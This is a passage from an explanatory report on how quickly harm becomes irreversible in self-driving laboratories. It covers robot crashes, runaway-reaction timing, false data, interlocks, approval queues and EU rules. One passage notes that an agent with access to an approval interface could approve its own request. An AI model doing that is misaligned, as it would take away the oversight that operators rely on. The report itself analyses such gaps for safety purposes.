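| Flow reactor | One an hour | 8 | About €32 at RoboChem-Flex's prices |

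These are upper limits, because campaigns rarely keep up their full rate. RoboChem-Flex completed 23 valid runs in 128 hours, an average of 1.4 per eight hours. The original limit of 20 injections would have ended the Toronto campaign after five hours. At RAISE, the operator approved runs a few at a time, so the robot would have run out of approved work within minutes.

The total loss also has a part that doesn't grow with the delay:

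loss = affected runs × loss per run + one-off damage

If a robot arm breaks a glass door on the first run, replacing the door costs the same whether somebody stops the campaign a minute later or the next morning. How much harm a veto can prevent therefore depends on how soon each kind of harm becomes irreversible.

| Harm | When it becomes irreversible | Evidence below |
|---|---|---|
| Robot collisions and spills | Within seconds | Documented crashes |
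| Runaway reactions and toxic releases | Within minutes or hours | Undated reports, calculations and a simulation |
| Spoiled samples and spent reagents | With each run | Documented losses |
| False data | Gets worse until somebody finds it | Documented losses |
| Hazardous products | As soon as a run has made them | Warnings and preventive checks |

Some warnings go well beyond the documented cases. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures, and King fears that AI scientists could "automate error". More concretely, *Safe-SDL* lists reactions that overwhelmed their cooling, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and lapses in biological containment, but it gives no dates, places or losses, so readers cannot tell how common these incidents were or how much damage they caused.

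### Collisions and spills

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry with robot arms. *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* (Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, 2022) describes 25 runs that researchers supervised there. Three ended in a crash: twice an arm and the door of a powder-weighing device collided, and once an arm hit a syringe pump.

In 12 of the 25 runs, somebody was steering an arm with a joystick. All three crashes happened in the 13 automated runs, a rate of 23%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 54%. A research laboratory that keeps trying out new scripts probably also crashes more often than one that repeats a tested procedure. Still, supervision did not prevent these crashes. It did help with slower mistakes, since an operator who had put the wrong vials next to the arm could end the run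 from the computer.

The speed of the arms explains the difference. In a separate test, the researchers moved an arm at 100 to 250 millimetres per second. If a person takes two seconds to recognise a wrong movement and press a button, the arm travels another 20 to 50 centimetres, enough to reach the next instrument on a crowded bench. Network delay adds much less movement, because commands sent through a rented cloud server took about 60 milliseconds on average, and the arm moves at most 15 millimetres in that time.

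*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the glass door of the powder-weighing device in the same laboratory has broken several times because a programmer forgot the command that opens it. If the programmer instead forgot the command to collect a vial from the device, nothing would happen until the next cycle, when the arm would bring a new vial and hit the old one. Somebody who noticed the forgotten vial would have one cycle to stop the run.

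Spills happen just as quickly but can stay unnoticed for much longer. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that a mobile robot's usual laser scanners and force sensors can't detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle on the floor. A robot could therefore drive through a spill and spread it around the laboratory before anyone knew. *PREVENT* adds that hazards like these have led to deaths, though it doesn't attribute the deaths to robots.

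Severity ratings for robot failures can be a misleading measure of harm. In the simulated accidents of Wang and colleagues, "fatal level" means damaged equipment that needs manual intervention, while spilled liquid is classed as "risk level". For the person who has to clean up, a toxic spill could easily be worse than damaged equipment.

### How long does a runaway reaction leave?

A runaway reaction produces heat faster than its surroundings can remove it, which speeds up the reaction and produces even more heat. Unstable chemicals can also release flammable and toxic gases as they react or decompose, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025). Manufacturers add inhibitors to prevent this, but the inhibitors run out over time, including during a long pause in a campaign.

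Chemists express the time available as the time to maximum rate, or TMR. Lab Manager defines it as the time a runaway takes to reach its highest rate of heat generation if no heat escapes. Knowing it tells operators whether they have 10 minutes or 10 hours to restore the cooling or empty the reactor. A standard approximation is:

TMR = c × R × T² ÷ (q × E)

Here T is the starting temperature in kelvins, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by 1 °C, and q is the heat a kilogram gives off each second at T. R is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction speeds up as it warms.

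Suppose the mixture in the queue of four runs can decompose and has a TMR of 24 hours at 60 °C. NETZSCH's *Thermal risk assessment in chemical processes* calls the temperature at which the TMR is 24 hours "TD24". If c is 2,000 joules and E is 100,000 joules per mole, a kilogram of the mixture gives off about 0.2 watts at 60 °C. That would warm it by less than 0.4 °C in the first hour, which hardly anybody would notice.

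The four runs differ only in temperature, but the time they leave for a response differs enormously:

| Starting temperature | TMR | Who could still respond |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 9 days | Somebody returning after a long weekend |
| 60 °C | 24 hours | Somebody who checks every morning |
| 80 °C | 3.5 hours | Somebody who gets an alert and comes in |
| 100 °C | 38 minutes | Somebody already in the laboratory |

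The chemist who found a leaking tube at 06:00 took five hours and five minutes to respond, which would have been too long at 80 °C. At 100 °C, the 40-minute journey alone would have been too long.

The real deadline is earlier than the TMR, because the cooling has to remove heat faster than the reaction produces it. In this approximation, the heat output after a time t is:

heat output = starting output ÷ (1 − t ÷ TMR)

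When the mixture starts at 80 °C, its heat output doubles after an hour and three-quarters, by which time it has warmed by 7 °C. After three hours and eight minutes, the heat output is ten times its starting value and the temperature has risen by 24 °C. Someone who checks halfway through may see only a slight rise in temperature, and by the time the reading looks alarming, there may be 20 minutes left.

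A cooling failure can shorten the time further. The unreacted material in Run 2 could warm the liquid from 60 to 80 °C. If the solvent doesn't boil first, the TMR falls from 24 hours to 3.5 hours. In process engineering, the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction is the temperature that the intended reaction can reach by itself. The definition in a glossary from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, assumes that the feed stops as soon as the cooling fails. If the pump keeps running until somebody notices, the liquid can get hotter than this maximum.

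The probability of a runaway can't be measured directly, so Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* judges it by the time left to regain control. Mettler Toledo, which makes instruments for these measurements, recommends risk classes proposed by Francis Stoessel. In their common three-level form, the probability is low if the time to maximum rate (TMR) is more than 24 hours and high if it is less than eight hours, a shorter time than many laboratories stand empty every night.

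All these times are worst cases, since a real vessel loses some heat to the room. Mettler Toledo nevertheless urges the utmost caution in estimating the TMR. An optimiser makes the TMR harder to estimate because it keeps proposing mixtures that nobody has measured. A value measured at 60 °C is of little use for predicting a run at 100 °C with twice the catalyst.

### Samples and reagents

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* gives using up reagents and contaminating wells as examples of irreversible steps. Such losses grow steadily, so an earlier veto nearly always prevents some of them.

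On a liquid handler, the relevant unit of harm is the well rather than the run. At five seconds per well, the robot in the live test of *AEGIS* could fill two more wells before the monitor's pause took effect. Without a monitor, it could fill 5,760 wells (60 plates) in eight hours, if supplied with enough plates.

In 2026, the operator of RoboChem-Flex discarded seven runs after the analysis program crashed. The materials cost only about €28, or €4 a run. The six runs after the crash took roughly four to six hours of robot time, but the main loss was probably the operator's time that morning.

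The materials can be worth far more than that. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, warns that an error during an overnight cell culture could ruin an experiment and set a laboratory back by months. The company gives no example, and the warning appears in an announcement of its error-recovery software. But the warning is plausible for cells that take weeks to grow, since one bad run at the end can destroy all the earlier work.

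### False data

Pausing the equipment prevents further waste but leaves false results in the record. *AEGIS* describes a silently failed run as producing "corrupted data that compounds" with each model update. The false 180° angles at RAISE had this effect, leading the optimiser to avoid mixtures that might have been good.

In Liverpool, 179 vials passed through the saturated detector between the first visible fault and the change of conditions, if the team numbered its samples in order. Most of those readings were probably fine. Much of the harm came after people had found the problem, in the 48 vials of remeasurements and the 64 affected when the model mixed up old and new results.

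False data spread faster when the optimiser uses new results more often. Suppose a sensor starts giving false readings just before the first of eight flow reactions. If the optimiser proposes one run at a time, false readings influence its choice of the other seven. If it proposed all eight in advance, the readings are still wrong, but they haven't influenced any of the choices. Someone who finds the fault before the next batch is proposed can correct or repeat the measurements.

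*Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis in which an error passed from one reaction to the next. One step made the intended product along with a by-product of exactly the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system treated the step as a success and continued, ending up with a complex mixture instead of the target compound. The mass spectrum would have given a person with a veto no reason to doubt the first result. The laboratory's remedy was to add NMR as a second kind of measurement.

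*AI for Science in Space* notes that treating every unwanted result as a hardware fault can suppress informative observations. A chemist who vetoes all further runs near an unexpected result of zero may remove the most useful part of the campaign.

### Hazardous products

A veto can prevent a run from making a toxic or explosive compound, but it can't remove what earlier runs have already made. If a flow reactor produces 50 milligrams per run and completes one run an hour, 400 milligrams will collect in the vial over eight unattended hours. Ending the campaign at that point may be right, but somebody still has to identify the compound and dispose of it safely.

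*Safe-SDL* describes how ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, checks requested compounds before it plans a synthesis. The agent compares them with lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors, and screens them for explosive hazards. Such lists can only catch compounds that somebody has requested by name or structure. They would miss an unexpected by-product, and the measurement might miss it too if it had the same mass as the product.

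### Many late vetoes cost very little

This may overstate the harm for many campaigns. A night of pointless injections in Toronto would have used only a few microlitres of sample. On RoboChem-Flex, eight wasted runs would cost €128 in total, counting the robot's time at €12 per run. If that happened one night in 20, the average loss would be €6.40 a night, far less than paying somebody to stay awake.

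Small vessels are also safer. A 1-millilitre vial has ten times as much surface per millilitre of liquid as a 1-litre flask of the same shape, so it loses heat much faster. A mixture that could overheat uncontrollably in the flask may barely warm up in the vial. Even if it does overheat, it releases a thousandth of the energy.

If the runs are the only thing at risk, it is reasonable to let cheap campaigns run overnight and accept that some vetoes will come late. However, a crash can break the same expensive instrument whether the vial holds one millilitre or a hundred, and false data from a tiny sample can mislead an optimiser as badly as false data from a large one.

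Waste from small runs can also accumulate. If eight flow reactions each send 30 millilitres to the same waste bottle, it holds 240 millilitres by morning. An oxidant from one run could react with the solvent from another in the bottle, where nobody set a temperature limit. A laboratory that relies on small runs to limit harm should therefore check where their waste collects.

### Where a person's veto can't be the main safeguard

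A person's veto can be the main safeguard only if even the slowest likely response would come before the harm becomes irreversible. Collisions happen too fast for this, even when somebody is watching. *Safe-SDL* mentions another process that is too fast, flash Joule heating, which heats materials above 3,000 kelvins within milliseconds. A runaway reaction with a time to maximum rate (TMR) of 38 minutes may leave enough time for a veto at noon but not at midnight, when people are likely to respond more slowly. A veto can't be the main safeguard against hazardous products unless somebody examines the run before it starts. If the data are false, people may have days to act without knowing that there is anything to veto.

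These cases need interlocks, which act without waiting for a person, or checks before the work begins. A hotplate's built-in temperature limit is a simple interlock. But Wattoo and colleagues point out that a limit inside one device can't prevent an accident between two devices. A robot arm's built-in limits may stop it from driving into the bench but not from hitting another arm.

Their tool, RABIT, therefore compares every command with rules for the whole bench, such as "an arm can't enter a device whose door is closed". If a command breaks a rule, RABIT stops the experiment before the command reaches the equipment. The check takes about 0.03 seconds, while a person might need about two. If RABIT also simulates the arm's path, the check takes about two seconds and roughly doubles the total time per command.

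To test RABIT, a colleague made 16 dangerous changes to scripts for a mock-up bench with inexpensive arms and cardboard instruments. The first version detected eight of them. The table shows the results after the team had improved the rules:

| What the change could have caused | Changes | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the bench or cheap equipment | 6 | 4 |
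| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

Adding the path simulation raised the number of changes RABIT caught from 12 to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms and caught all the changes that could have damaged expensive equipment. But the team improved the rules after seeing which changes the rules had missed, so the final score probably overstates how well the tool works. In one early test, an arm smashed a vial into the bench before RABIT raised an alarm, because the rules didn't account for the length of the vial in the gripper. RABIT also can't detect whether a gripper is empty, so it let experiments continue without a vial.

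Reactions need a different kind of check. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI planner that proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The software rejected the command because a simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor could handle. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed. Such a check can prevent a runaway reaction that would be too fast for a person to stop. But it depends on a good model of the reaction, and *Safe-SDL* notes that a new reaction may need much more cautious limits until somebody has measured it. Pressure vessels also have a relief valve or a disk that bursts, which works even if all the software fails.

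A person still needs to make some checks before the campaign starts. RoboChem-Flex's software won't start any chemistry until a technician at the robot has confirmed that the vials are in the right places. This takes a few minutes and catches misplaced vials, which nobody could detect from the queue.

Interlocks have weaknesses too. Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection* describes a switch for an open-source laboratory robot that trips when a collision twists the tool out of its seat. The switch can limit the damage, but it reacts only after contact. RABIT's sudden stop can itself be a hazard if it leaves an arm holding a volatile liquid where somebody might bump into it.

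People can also switch interlocks off. Agilent makes a laboratory robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that should stop the robot when somebody reaches through them, but the robot keeps moving if the interlock key is set to "Bypass". At the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, staff told Wattoo and colleagues that they had given up their safety sensors because of concerns about false alarms and malfunctions. If a laboratory relies on an interlock to act faster than a person can, it should check that the interlock is still on before each unattended campaign.

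## How can a campaign be arranged so that a veto arrives in time?

A veto can work against harm that develops slowly enough for people to prevent, if they can see the run for long enough before it starts. A laboratory can allow this time by making each run wait, or by having the optimiser propose runs well before the equipment needs them.

### A wait before each run, or a queue

Suppose runs take 15 minutes and the scheduler holds each one for five minutes before starting it. Each run then takes up 20 minutes of the instrument's time, so four runs an hour become three. In general, a wait of W before runs of length L costs this share of the throughput:

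W ÷ (L + W)

How much waiting for a possible veto slows a campaign depends heavily on how long the runs are. *Virtual Laboratories* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of solar-cell materials in which each ageing test took 100 hours, so an hour's wait would hardly have mattered. RAISE's measurements take one minute, so even a five-minute wait would slow the campaign severely.

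| Length of a run | Throughput lost to a 5-minute wait | Throughput lost to a 60-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 50% |
| 100 hours | Less than 0.1% | 1% |

A queue gives people time to veto a run without leaving the instrument idle. If runs take 15 minutes and the optimiser tops the queue up to four waiting runs whenever a run starts, a new proposal waits for the run that has just started and the three queued ahead of it, which takes 4 × 15 = 60 minutes. The queue also saves a little time because the next proposal can be worked out while the instrument is busy. In the replays by Liu and colleagues, the agent needed roughly a minute of reasoning per injection.

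The drawback is that the optimiser chooses each run without the results of the four runs ahead of it. On a single instrument, the notice before each run is the number of missing results times the length of a run.

| Arrangement for 15-minute runs | Runs an hour | Notice | Results missing at each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | 4 | None | 0 |
| 5-minute wait | 3 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 60-minute wait | 0.8 | 60 minutes | 0 |
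| Queue topped up to four | 4 | 60 minutes | 4 |
| Four runs proposed together, then the next four | 4 | 0 to 45 minutes | 0 to 3 |

The last arrangement is weaker than it looks, because the first run of each batch starts at once and nobody can veto it.

The notice before each run has to cover the time between checks plus the time to decide and act, so that somebody has at least one chance to veto every run. A chemist who checks once an hour and needs up to 15 minutes to respond needs 75 minutes' notice, or a queue of five 15-minute runs. A five-minute wait is long enough only for somebody already at the screen.

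A laboratory can also delay only unusual runs. If software flags one run in ten and holds it for five minutes, ten runs take 155 minutes, compared with 200 if every run is held, and the instrument still completes 3.9 runs an hour.

### What the missing results cost

Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023), in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, measured how much worse a search performs when results are missing, using a simulated laboratory. They fitted a model to 177 real runs from a robot that made conductive coatings, then ran optimisers on it while withholding the latest 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 results. Each search made 100 observations, and they averaged over 30 searches. They measured performance by cumulative regret, which is the gap between the best result so far and the true best, summed over the whole search.

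Regret rose with the number of missing results. Three selection rules performed about equally well and all beat random choice, but none removed this increase. Adding another variable to the search seemed to do more harm than adding delay. A laboratory that wants more time to veto experiments might therefore offset the harm from delay by holding constant a setting that hardly matters.

Wen and colleagues studied laboratories that work like a conveyor belt, with several samples at different stages. With four stages, nine experiments fit into the time that three would take one after another. The optimiser in such a laboratory already chooses experiments before some earlier results are in, but each run starts as soon as it is chosen, so nobody has advance notice in which to veto it. If three results are already missing at each choice, adding a queue of two raises that to five.

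Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, are more encouraging. For one common selection rule, they show that the average shortfall from the true best after n results is at most proportional to:

√(ξ × log n × Ψ ÷ n)

Here Ψ measures how much can be learned about the function from n results, and ξ is the penalty for choosing while other results are missing. ξ has an upper limit that doesn't depend on n, so the penalty doesn't keep growing in a long campaign, but it can still be large. If ξ were four times as high, the bound would double, and bringing it back down would take roughly four times as many results.

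Riegler and colleagues also ran tests on computer tasks, with up to 20 evaluations in progress at once. Ordinary selection rules rarely proposed a pending point again, and they matched or beat rules designed to keep new proposals away from pending ones. A new result arrived before each proposal and changed the model, which was usually enough to move the next choice elsewhere. A veto adds no new result, so this effect doesn't stop the rules from proposing a vetoed run again.

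Studies differ on how much a campaign loses by choosing experiments in batches. In *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025), choosing one point at a time needed the fewest evaluations and larger batches generally needed more, though their final results were competitive. *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) found that batches of one, four and eight gave similar results for a similar number of simulations of a laser experiment. In *ChemBOMAS* (2025), batch size made very little difference to the best result found in stored data on chemical reactions.

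How the optimiser fills a batch can also matter. *Choosing a suitable acquisition function for batch Bayesian optimization* (2025) found that, on a noisy test problem, optimisation improved faster with rules that score the whole batch together than with one that picks experiments one at a time. All these results come from simulations or stored data, so the loss of efficiency in a real laboratory may differ. A laboratory with enough old data could estimate its own loss as Wen and colleagues did.

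With 15-minute runs, a queue completes four runs in the time it takes to complete three with a five-minute wait between runs. The queue therefore finishes sooner unless the missing results increase the number of runs needed by more than a third. If samples are more valuable than time, waiting is better whenever the queue would use even one extra run. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest running expensive experiments one at a time and cheap ones in parallel.

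Sometimes the equipment already allows time for a review. The solar-cell laboratory in *Machine Learning with Knowledge Constraints for Process Optimization* (2021) chose batches of 20 because its slowest machine, an evaporator, could hold 20 samples. All 20 recipes exist before anybody loads the evaporator, so a colleague could review them during preparation without delaying the results.

### What silence should mean

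Software also needs a rule for when nobody answers. UniteLabs, a laboratory software company, offers a step that pauses a run until an operator confirms it. According to UniteLabs' *Human in the Loop*, the run fails if nobody responds within an hour, unless the laboratory sets a different limit. VAILabs, the software that Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues present, instead moves on to the next stage if it detects no input, although a researcher can pause it at any stage and change the settings.

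If nobody responds in time, the campaign can proceed with steps that are easy to repeat, such as taking a detector reading or injecting 0.2 microlitres of a sample, but it should fail any irreversible step, such as using the last of a reagent or heating a powder that may give off toxic gas.

For steps in between, a laboratory can compare the cost of refusing a run with the cost of letting it proceed. Suppose 2% of runs are bad, an hour of idle robot time costs €12, and each run takes an hour. Refusing a run costs €12. Letting it proceed costs 0.02 × (€12 + H) on average, where H is the other damage from a bad run. Letting it proceed is cheaper if H is below €588, and refusing it is cheaper if H is above that. A few euros' worth of wasted solvent is far below this threshold, but a ruined cell culture may be far above it.

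Letting a run fail when nobody answers a question in time is safe only if the sample can wait. A timeout does no harm before the robot has touched anything, but if the question comes between adding a reagent and cooling the mixture, the reaction may continue for an hour before the run fails. The programmer should put the question at a point where the sample can wait for the full time limit, and specify what to clean up if no answer comes.

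A failed run may also stop the whole queue, as it normally does in Bluesky. If a question asked at 23:00 times out at midnight and stops the queue, the laboratory could lose 36 fifteen-minute runs before 09:00. If the other runs don't depend on the answer, it is better to skip the doubtful one and continue.

*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes software in which a person approves or rejects each action an agent requests, or switches on automatic approval. Many laboratories would want something in between, such as automatic approval for a camera and manual approval for a heater. The agent can also write a workflow for the person to inspect and edit before it runs. However, in the paper's colour-mixing example, the workflow shows 12 rounds and the order of the steps but not the volumes, because the software chooses those as it goes. Approving the workflow therefore doesn't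 replace a veto on individual runs.

### Hold points, staffed hours and caps

A hold point is a place in a procedure where work can't continue until a person allows it. It is useful for problems that the queue doesn't show. In one example in UniteLabs' *HITL basics*, the operator must confirm that a plate is in its slot before the robot dispenses liquid. In another, the procedure pauses when a sensor can't find the plate, so that somebody can reseat it and the software can try again. The technician's check of the vials on RoboChem-Flex is a hold point in real use. These examples don't show how often people click "confirm" without looking.

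UniteLabs' hold points work only at the top level of a workflow, so if a hazardous step is inside a nested part, the programmer has to request approval earlier. Any program with access to the interface can resume a paused run. This lets a laboratory put an approval button on a phone, but an agent with the same access could approve its own request.

Restricting risky runs to staffed hours protects against harm that somebody awake and on site could prevent. It loses much less time than stopping everything at night, which would lose about as much time as RoboChem-Flex did when it stood idle for 49 hours, mostly at night. The optimiser needs enough safe runs to fill the night.

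A cap limits how many runs can start before a person checks in. If a wasted run costs €16, a cap of ten limits the loss from wasted runs to €160, but it doesn't limit the one-off damage from a collision. The cap works even if nobody notices a fault, because runs stop at the cap unless someone checks in. At RAISE, the operator's habit of approving a few runs at a time had this effect. The Toronto limit on injections covered the whole campaign, so it capped the total without requiring anyone to check in partway through.

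### Amendments, shared stops and rehearsals

People need a way to change an approved limit without bypassing the approval, and the Toronto software did not provide one. When a limit is changed, the campaign software should show the old and new values, record who changed them and why, and check the waiting runs again. It makes sense to let anybody on the team tighten a limit immediately but require a new approval to loosen one, because waiting for approval to tighten a limit would delay changes that make the campaign safer.

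Anybody in the room should also be able to stop the work, in case the person in charge is away. In the software that Liu and colleagues built, users can reach only the campaigns they have permission to see, so a colleague who smells solvent might be unable to open the page with the emergency stop. Somebody at the instrument could still block new injections by operating the instrument through the manufacturer's program, as happened by accident in Toronto. Only somebody who knows why the work stopped should restart it.

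Rehearsals reveal stops that don't work or have surprising effects. Toronto's two stop controls remain untested, and Liu and colleagues list as future work a test in which a preset condition pauses the campaign and a person decides whether to resume it. A laboratory could start with water in the reactor. An operator would press stop during an addition, time how long the pump takes to halt, and check the cooling, the stirrer and the front of the queue. Operators should also practise restarting. The remote repairs at Livermore suggest that a few repetitions can help a lot.

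### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't set a minimum veto window.

This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, includes human oversight among the duties that an amendment postponed. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

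Most laboratory optimisers probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product. White & Case explain that software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically qualify if its failure creates no health or safety risk. An optimiser that only chooses catalyst amounts may fit that description, but software that controls a reactor's emergency cooling would not.

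The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory's own research agent may qualify, but a commercial system that factories also use for quality control probably would not.

The rules for machinery are older and more concrete. Machines generally need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, unless a stop would not reduce the risk. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the current rules, Directive 2006/42/EC, cover new machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027, with no transition period in which both the directive and the new regulation apply. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the new regulation applies from the next day, and its safety requirements are in Annex III.

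Both sets of machinery rules exclude machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A commercial liquid handler is therefore likely to come with a stop that meets the rules, but a laboratory that builds its own temporary rig may have to design one. Employers still have a general duty to provide safe equipment.

### A five-day plan for one reactor

Suppose a chemist has five days to find the best temperature and amount of catalyst for a reaction. Each run takes 30 minutes, so the reactor could complete 48 a day. The temperature can range from 40 to 75 °C. If the cooling fails, the reaction takes 24 hours to reach its maximum rate from 60 °C, but only about five and a half hours from 75 °C. This is called the time to maximum rate (TMR). Runs above 60 °C therefore take place only while somebody is in the laboratory.

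The optimiser keeps three runs in the queue, which gives the chemist 90 minutes' notice of each one. During the day, the chemist checks the queue every hour and needs up to 15 minutes to respond, so a veto arrives with at least 15 minutes to spare. The optimiser has to choose each new run before three earlier results are available, which is one of the delays that Wen and colleagues simulated.

Runs above 60 °C need the chemist's approval, and the request appears as soon as a run joins the queue. If no answer comes in time, the scheduler skips the run and starts the next one. Cooler runs start unless somebody vetoes them. At most 16 runs can start between check-ins.

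| Time | What happens | If nobody responds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:30 | The chemist reviews the raw signals and the queue | The queue stays stopped | 0 |
| 09:30–17:00 | Runs at up to 75 °C | Hot runs drop out; cooler ones start | 15 |
| 17:00–22:00 | Runs at up to 60 °C, after a check at 17:00 | Runs start | 10 |
| 22:00–06:00 | Runs at up to 60 °C, after a check from home at 22:00 | Runs start | 16 |
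| 06:00–09:00 | The reactor waits because it has reached the cap | The queue stays stopped | 0 |

The reactor completes 41 runs a day instead of 48, a loss of about 15%. If the chemist forgets the 22:00 check, the reactor reaches its cap at 01:00 and completes only 31 runs. At 09:00 the optimiser has every result, so the chemist can replace the three waiting runs with ones chosen using those results.

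The optimiser's temperature limit drops to 60 °C at 15:30, because runs it proposes then will start at 17:00. But if somebody pauses the queue for an hour at 16:00, an approved run at 70 °C could be delayed into the evening, so the scheduler also has to check the temperature and the time again just before each run starts. Skipping or vetoing a run brings the later ones forward by 30 minutes, which shortens their notice. If that happens often, the laboratory should keep a fourth run waiting.

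Before the campaign, the chemist and a colleague spend an hour rehearsing the stops with water in the reactor. The colleague should have no account on the system, so that the rehearsal tests whether anyone in the room can stop the work.

Under this plan, people can veto 21 of the 41 runs: all 15 during the day and the three waiting at each of the 17:00 and 22:00 checks. The other 20 start without anyone reviewing them, so their safety depends on the temperature limit, the cap and any automatic monitors. If the cooling fails just after the 22:00 check, the chemist will find out 11 hours later, which is less than half the TMR at 60 °C. But if unreacted material could heat the mixture well above 60 °C, 11 hours might be too long, and the reactor would need an interlock.

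The 15% figure could also be too low. If the best conditions are above 60 °C, the night runs may contribute little, leaving only 15 useful runs a day. The missing results may increase the number of runs needed as well.

A five-minute wait before every run, day and night, would also allow about 41 runs a day (1,440 minutes ÷ 35). The optimiser would have every earlier result before each choice, but somebody would have to be ready to respond within five minutes at any hour.
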